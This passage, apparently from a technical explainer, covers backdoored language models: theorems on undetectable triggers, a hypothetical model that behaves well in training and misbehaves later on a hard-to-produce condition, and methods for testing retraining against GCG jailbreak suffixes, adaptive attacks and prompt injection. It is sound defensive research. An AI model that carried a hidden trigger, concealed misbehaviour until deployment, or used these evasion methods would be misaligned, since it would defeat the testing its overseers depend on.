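| Any classifier | the finished model | find an input that sets off the backdoor | forging digital signatures |
| Small random-feature networks | the random numbers used in training | tell the model from a clean one | certain lattice problems, or finding a sparse pattern in noisy data |
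| Transformers | the weights | find an input that sets off the backdoor | breaking the cryptography in the weights |
| Polynomial-size circuits | the function itself | recognise the trigger when it arrives | undoing the obfuscation |

An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to the training data controls none of these things. Kaneko proves that such an attacker can't install a backdoor with this kind of protection if the secret rule affects only the labels, meaning which examples get the bad answer. Training on the poisoned examples must produce a model that can tell triggers from other inputs, or the backdoor wouldn't work. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and get an equally accurate detector, so poisoning can't teach a model a rule that nobody can learn from examples.

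Kaneko tested this on lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the easy version, the backdoor fired if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, it depended on a sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight. After training on 10,000 triggers, the four attacked models followed the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recognised it with 85% to 93% accuracy. On the hard rule, both sets of models stayed at about 50%. The attacked models had memorised many of their training examples but hadn't learned the rule.

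This helps defenders who have examples of the trigger, but it does not help GCG. A random 15-token password is easy to spot in a set of poisoned texts but may be impossible to find without them. Kaneko explicitly treats reconstructing a trigger rule as a separate problem from detecting a backdoor, producing a single trigger or removing the behaviour, and proves a result only about reconstruction.

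### Whether the assumptions still hold

Nobody has proved the cryptographic assumptions behind the theorem about classifiers, but the theorem needs only one secure signature scheme, so an attacker could replace a broken scheme with one that is still secure. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST, the US standards agency.

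The exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which held that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time, is now known to be false. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that a simpler refutation followed the original proofs within about a month. The backdoor theorems need problems that take longer than polynomial time, but not necessarily exponential time.

The result may affect lattice problems, which matter for the small random-feature networks. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) prompted ChatGPT to derive a faster attack on some lattice problems from the same line of work. The attack is still slower than polynomial time and depends on a theorem from the earlier proofs. Its constants are so large that Smart identifies no practical point at which it would beat existing methods.

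AI has been more successful against particular designs. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to break eight published cryptographic constructions and found that every failure was "one level above the assumption it rests on". A cryptographic backdoor could fail in the same way if its maker built it carelessly. As of early December 2026, the assumptions behind the theorems had not been broken, but a defender might have some hope against a particular implementation.

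### A condition that nobody can produce yet

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the recognition game, had earlier proposed a simpler example that needs no secret key. Suppose the film chatbot gives away endings only if a message contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. Checking proposed factors takes one multiplication, but finding them is much harder, just as it is easier to check that 89 × 97 = 8,633 than to factor 8,633. Adversarial training can't produce the input, even if the trainers know exactly what the trigger is. If somebody later publishes the factors, anyone can include them in a message to make the chatbot give away endings.

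*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* extends the example to any condition that is easier to check than to bring about. It concerns a model that behaves well during training so that it can misbehave afterwards, which makes the date a natural condition. Testers can't easily fake a whole year of news, even though they can type a future date. The condition might even be one that nobody knows is possible, and then testers can't tell whether there is anything to find.

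Christiano proposes that the search return a description of an input instead of the input itself. The description might be something like "a message that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and the trainers would penalise the model if it would behave badly on such a message. For this to work, a good model must be able to behave well on every description the search may use, and the search must be able to find a description on which the model behaves badly, if one exists. The trainers also need a way to judge what the model would do with a message they can't write.

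Latent adversarial training is a practical method related to this idea, because changing the activations can imitate the effect of an input that nobody can produce. It may fail if the model computes the condition in such a scrambled form that only a very large change would switch on the behaviour.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In published experiments, approximate versions of a planted trigger often work too, and the models tend to leak the trigger. The theorems therefore describe a harder problem than most defenders have faced so far. But an attacker might try to hide a backdoor from a search, which researchers usually don't do.

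A customer who pays a company to train a model could check the training instead of the result. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest demanding a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed procedure, using random numbers the customer supplied or verified. This works if the customer is only renting computers, but it is much harder if the customer also relies on the company to decide how to train the model.

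Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, take another approach and compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. Their starting point is an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 10, keeping only the last digit, and somebody has made it give a wrong answer for 3 + 4. Instead of asking for 3 + 4, pick a random number such as 6 and ask for three other results:

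$$3+6=9,\qquad 4-6=8,\qquad 9+8=7 \pmod{10}$$

The answer is correct, and the program never had to compute 3 + 4. If 15% of its answers were wrong at random, all three steps would be right about 61% of the time, so a majority vote over many random numbers would nearly always be correct.

The same idea works for a model that predicts a number, if the true answers lie close to a linear function of the inputs. The defender picks two random points on a line through the input, runs the model on them and extrapolates from the results to the input. Repeating this and taking the median gives a safe answer, because an attacker can't corrupt many inputs without making the model visibly inaccurate. The defender doesn't need access to the weights or new labelled data.

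The method needs a very accurate model to start with. With 100 input features, guaranteeing a house price to within $10,000 requires a model that is accurate to within $5 on most houses. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have similar results for polynomials and for functions dominated by a few simple patterns, but all of these results require the true answers to have a simple form. Good chatbot replies have no known form like this, so the method is not yet a defence for language models. The dummy backdoors of Iwahana and colleagues also remove a trigger without finding it, and they work on chat models, but only experiments support them.

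### What a failed search establishes

"The search failed", "no trigger exists" and "the behaviour is gone" are different claims. A failed search is evidence only about the strings it could have found, given its target, the string length and where it placed the strings. It is weak evidence about a trigger such as a Shakespearean style, and no evidence about a trigger that requires a secret key.

The claim that no trigger exists covers every possible input, and ordinary testing can't establish it. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers a model that fails at random with some unknown probability, and treats every probability as equally likely beforehand. If the model behaves well on n tests, the chance of at least one failure in the next m uses is:

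$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

After 10,000 clean tests, the chance of at least one failure in the next 10,000 uses is still about 50%. This estimate assumes that the uses resemble the tests, but an attacker who has a trigger will deliberately use inputs that differ from them.

A defender can remove a behaviour even if the model still detects the trigger, for example by retraining only the last layer. A model that never had a planted trigger can also show the behaviour, because a jailbreak suffix may still produce it. Showing that a found trigger no longer works doesn't rule out other triggers.

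Adversarial training can leave a backdoor in place and make it harder to detect, according to earlier work cited by Bullwinkel and colleagues and by Sheshadri and colleagues, who describe the backdoor as strengthened. If GCG finds a working string before retraining but not afterwards, the backdoor may be gone, or the model may have learned to respond only to a more exact version of the trigger.

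## Testing a model after retraining

Entering the found trigger again is a weak first test of a retrained model, because the model trained on that string and will nearly always pass. It is better to decide first how to score answers, since every later result depends on the scoring, and then to work from known triggers towards unknown ones. Brief fine-tuning can show whether the behaviour comes back, but it changes the weights, so it should be done last and on a copy.

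### Scoring the whole answer

When a backdoor makes a model reply with one fixed sentence, the usual attack success rate (ASR) counts how often that exact sentence appears, so a model that changes one word of it counts as repaired. A 2026 experiment measured how misleading this can be. It used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned to answer "I am sorry. I can not help with that" whenever a prompt contained "Current Year: 2024", and tested two published repairs. One switches off the attention heads that contribute most to the backdoor. The other subtracts those heads' average activity on triggered prompts from the activations at one layer.

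With 32 heads switched off, Llama gave the exact sentence on 65% of 256 new triggered prompts, down from nearly 100%. But another 58 answers were close variations, such as "We are sorry", and others were refusals in different words. Counting all of these, the backdoor still succeeded about 99% of the time.

For the fuller count, another language model sorted the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused. The experimenter then calculated a behavioural version of ASR:

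$$1-\frac{\text{share of good answers with the trigger}}{\text{share of good answers expected without it}}$$

After the subtraction repair, Llama gave good answers to 30.5% of triggered prompts, compared with an expected 65.6%, so the behavioural rate was about 54%. This means the repair removed 46% of the backdoor's effect, although it appeared to remove 95% when measured by exact matching. For Qwen, it removed 28%, compared with 75% by exact matching. Selecting the repair layer by exact matching also led to the wrong choice. In Llama, this method selected layer 20, where 69.5% of answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that", although layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers.

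Neither repair involves retraining, but exact matching could hide the same problem in a retrained model. However, a repair that made the model worse at everything would raise the behavioural rate even if the trigger no longer did anything. The evaluator should therefore report the four categories separately and ask the repaired model the same questions without the trigger. In this experiment, switching off heads also made Qwen refuse some ordinary requests.

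Sorting whole answers also reveals trigger shifting, as measuring accuracy on triggered examples of every class does for a classifier.

By contrast, simple matching tends to overstate jailbreak success, because a model can begin with "Sure" and then refuse. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judging replies by their opening consistently overstated GCG's success compared with having GPT-4o judge their meaning. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens a model generates can also change a matching-based ASR by up to 30%, so they fixed that number at 512.

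They also tested the programs that judge the replies. For the film chatbot, the three tests would be an answer that refuses and then reveals the ending anyway, a random harmless paragraph, and an answer that reveals the ending of a different film. A good judge should count only the first as a success. Many earlier judges failed such tests.

### Known triggers, fragments and other types

Experimenters who planted the backdoor can test the real trigger, and they should also test parts of it. A three-word trigger gives 15 strings: three single words, six ordered pairs and six orders of all three. For longer triggers, random selections of the trigger's tokens are enough, as in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests. If the fragments stop working after retraining but the full phrase still works, the backdoor remains and has only become more specific.

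A defender who doesn't know the planted trigger could test the method on a copy of the model. A colleague would plant another backdoor in the copy and keep its trigger secret. The defender would then run the whole search and retraining, and the colleague would try the trigger on the retrained copy. This would estimate how well the method works on that kind of backdoor, and the defender would need to repeat the test for several kinds of behaviour.

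The tests should also include types of trigger that the training left out. New suffixes are a weak test for a model trained on suffixes, and strings at the start or in the middle of a prompt, writing styles, translations and rewritten requests are more informative. The evaluator should report the most successful attack as well as the average, since an attacker needs only one that works. In testing unlearned knowledge, Diamant and colleagues took the highest accuracy that any of several attacks recovered. They left out PAIR because its prompts sometimes gave away or hinted at the answer, so a correct reply didn't show that the model had kept the knowledge.

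### Repeating the search

The next step is to run GCG on the retrained model from fresh random strings, with a budget that should be larger than the one used in training. R2D2's training suffixes were only lightly optimised, so even a standard attack is a harder test than its training. Using several random seeds, longer suffixes and more than one target opening makes the test harder still. Continuing the search from strings that worked before retraining is also worthwhile, since some may need only a small change to work again.

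If a search on the retrained model finds nothing, the evaluator should run the same search on the model from before retraining as a control. If that also finds nothing, the search was too weak to test whether retraining worked.

*Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (2026) includes a control of this kind. It adapts GCG to diffusion language models, using suffixes of four to eight tokens and 50 steps. The attack failed on both diffusion models, while standard GCG with the same budget clearly degraded the performance of ordinary Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The conclusion covers only short gradient-based suffix attacks, and longer suffixes and larger budgets remain untested.

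### Gradient masking

Another reason for caution about the diffusion models is that the search may have failed because it had no reliable direction to follow. The models' gradients were large, but the loss jumped up and down during the search instead of moving steadily. This is called gradient masking, and it means that inputs that would make the model fail may exist, but the gradient doesn't lead towards them.

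In the earlier five-word example, the best swap, "drum eel", missed the shortlist because the gradient ranked it too low. If retraining left every true loss unchanged but altered the gradients so that all the helpful swaps moved to the bottom of the ranking, GCG would shortlist only bad swaps and its loss would stay high. Anyone who typed "drum eel" would still get the same result as before, and a search that ignored the gradient and tested all eight single swaps would find it.

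Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences for image classifiers at a leading conference relied on obfuscated gradients. The gradient was missing or wrong in some defences, and in others it changed randomly between runs or vanished or exploded over a very long computation. They designed attacks to get around these problems and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

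They list several warning signs, most of which have a rough equivalent in suffix search:

- a search without gradients does better than one with them
- random strings work where the search found nothing
- much longer suffixes don't raise the success rate
- the search fails even when it may change as much of the input as it likes

The first sign needs careful interpretation for text, because RAL, a search without gradients, ranked close to GCG even on ordinary models. Only a large win for the gradient-free search would therefore be suspicious.

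The absence of these signs doesn't rule out masking either. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes an image defence that adds random noise inside the network. The defence showed none of the signs but was still vulnerable to an attack that averaged the gradient over many runs to cancel the noise.

Plotting the loss can help. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) shows a loss surface so spiky that simple gradient descent was unlikely to succeed, and averaging over repeated runs partly smoothed it. For a token search, the evaluator can plot the loss at each step from several starting points and compare the curves with the original model's.

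### A misleading loss

A gradient-free search can also fail if the loss itself is misleading. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, create this problem for attackers on purpose. They choose some trap tokens, take random suffixes s, and make a copy s′ of each with trap tokens swapped in. Fine-tuning then reduces:

$$\max\big(0,\ \mathcal{L}(s')-\mathcal{L}(s)+\gamma\big)$$

Here 𝓛 is the usual loss on the target opening and γ is a margin. If a random suffix has a loss of 4.0 and γ is 0.5, the penalty is zero when the trap version's loss is 3.5 or lower. A search that follows the loss therefore moves towards the traps. A second term keeps the traps' loss high enough that they rarely work as jailbreaks. At a loss of 3.5, the model would begin with the target opening about 3% of the time.

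Du and colleagues report an average attack success rate below 0.01% against a range of suffix attacks. The protection also held when the attacker knew the trap suffixes. The defence may be useful, but it makes a failed search harder to interpret, because part of the training is designed to mislead the search. RAL would follow the same misleading loss as GCG, so an evaluator would also need attacks that don't use this loss, such as prompts written by people or a search guided by a judge's score of the whole reply.

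### What R2D2's high loss could mean

Mazeika and colleagues plotted GCG's loss during the search and found that it could not reach a low value on the R2D2 model, although it could on the same type of model without R2D2. They link this to the R2D2 model's much lower ASR. Few working suffixes may exist, or the search may be unable to find them. The model might also comply in words other than the target opening.

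RAL would help distinguish between the first two explanations. The evaluator would run RAL and GCG with the same target, suffix length and number of test strings, from several starting points, and repeat the comparison on the model without R2D2. If RAL reached a low loss on the R2D2 model where GCG could not, and the model complied in its replies, masked gradients would be the likely cause of GCG's failure. If both methods stalled, the evaluator would then change the target and score whole replies.

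The available evidence suggests a narrow defence more than masking. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) found that a gradient-free suffix search succeeded on 12% of requests against R2D2, not far above GCG's 6% on a different set. When they also changed the prompt format, success rose to between 90% and 100%. R2D2's training seems to have made working suffixes rare in the format it used, but left the model vulnerable in other formats.

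### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attacker knows how a defence works and designs the attack around it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences this way and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers for most of the defences reported attack success rates near zero. Some defences were against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which text that a model reads diverts it from the user's task.

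Three of the 12 defenses trained the model on examples of attacks. Attacks from a fixed set of prompt injections succeeded 2% of the time against one of these, MetaSecAlign, while an adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Circuit Breakers failed on every request when the attacker trained a language model to write the prompts.

Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence, so their results can't be used to rank the defences. The results are still a reason to include people in the testing. In a subset of the tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers as a group succeeded in every case. More than 500 people took part in the wider competition.

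The evaluator of a model retrained on GCG suffixes should tell the testers how long the training suffixes were, where they appeared and which refusals the model learned. A tester who knows that the suffixes always came at the end of a request will first try placing an attack elsewhere. Nasr and colleagues observe that training has given meaningful protection only when it optimises new attacks as the model changes, and only against the kinds of attack it includes.

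### Harmless requests and general ability

The evaluator also has to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, and ordinary questions are too easy a test. Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the same style as their harmful ones. These harmless requests are more likely to reveal a model that refuses because of wording.

A model that has unlearned hazardous knowledge needs a similar test. Diamant and colleagues sorted the forbidden questions in each field into 25 topics and had a language model write four safe questions on each topic. After Llama 3 8B unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge with ELM, its score fell by 6 percentage points on MMLU as a whole and by 4 on MMLU's school and college questions about the same field. Its score on the new safe questions fell from 97% to 38%, so even the MMLU questions about the same field missed most of the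 damage.

For the film chatbot, the questions might cover the cast, the opening scene, the running time and whether children would find the film upsetting. A hundred questions are enough to detect a large drop in the score but not a small one, because chance alone can move a score near 50% by about 10 points either way.

### Fine-tuning a copy

Brief fine-tuning tests whether the training removed a behaviour or only suppressed it. Sheshadri and colleagues did this with models that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They took two random examples from the forbidden text, trained on them repeatedly for up to 20 iterations, and tested the model after 5, 10 and 20. They kept the highest score and worked out how much of the lost accuracy had returned:

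$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{\text{accuracy after fine-tuning}-\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{original accuracy}-\text{accuracy after unlearning}}$$

On average, the two examples closed 74.7% of the gap in models trained without LAT and 59.9% in models trained with it. Two passages can't contain the answers to hundreds of other questions, so most of the recovered knowledge must still have been in the weights.

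LAT's advantage after fine-tuning comes partly from a lower starting accuracy. With gradient ascent alone, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 62.5% to 37.4%, then rose to 63.0% after fine-tuning. With LAT added, it fell to 26.9% and rose to 55.4%. The LAT model still ended lower, but it regained 28.5 points, compared with 25.6 for the other model.

These figures concern unlearned knowledge, and a backdoor would need a different test. Training the repaired model on triggered examples could teach it the behaviour from scratch, so the evaluator should also train a model that never had the backdoor on the same examples. If the repaired model learns the behaviour much faster, some of the old mechanism probably remains. The evaluator can also fine-tune a second copy of the repaired model on ordinary text and then try the known triggers, since customers often fine-tune models and might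 accidentally restore a backdoor.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a model fails each independent test with probability p. The chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a model passes all 300 tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on tests of that kind is at most 0.99%. That would still allow about 100 failures in 10,000 uses. Many of the published tests are much smaller. Zero failures on the 40 requests in the *MixAT* tests would allow a failure rate of up to 7.2%, and zero failures on the 99 in Iwahana and colleagues' dummy-backdoor tests would allow up to 3.0%.

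The bound also requires the tests to be independent. Three hundred requests with the same suffix test only one suffix. If the suffix mostly decides the outcome, 30 suffixes on ten requests each are closer to 30 independent tests than to 300. The bound also fails if the defender retrains the model after each failure and repeats the same tests, so the final test needs unused requests and triggers.

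The calculation does not apply to inputs from outside the test distribution, such as a planted phrase that none of the tests contained, and running more tests of the same kind would not change this.

| Check, in order | Failure it exposes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sort whole answers, with and without the trigger | The trigger causes a new wrong output | Train on correct answers |
| Try the planted trigger and parts of it | The protection covers only the found string | Train on the variants, or add LAT or a dummy backdoor |
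| Try types of trigger left out of training | The protection is too narrow | Train on more kinds of attack, and hold out new ones |
| Search again with a larger budget | The training search was too weak | Repeat the search and retraining |
| Search without gradients, then without the usual loss | The search failed for lack of a useful signal | Train against the attack that worked |
| Let informed people attack the model | The defence stops only familiar attacks | Retrain, then bring in new attackers |
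| Ask harmless questions close to the forbidden ones | The model refuses too much or has lost safe knowledge | Add similar harmless examples to the training |
| Fine-tune a copy | The behaviour was only suppressed | Try LAT, and restrict access to the weights |
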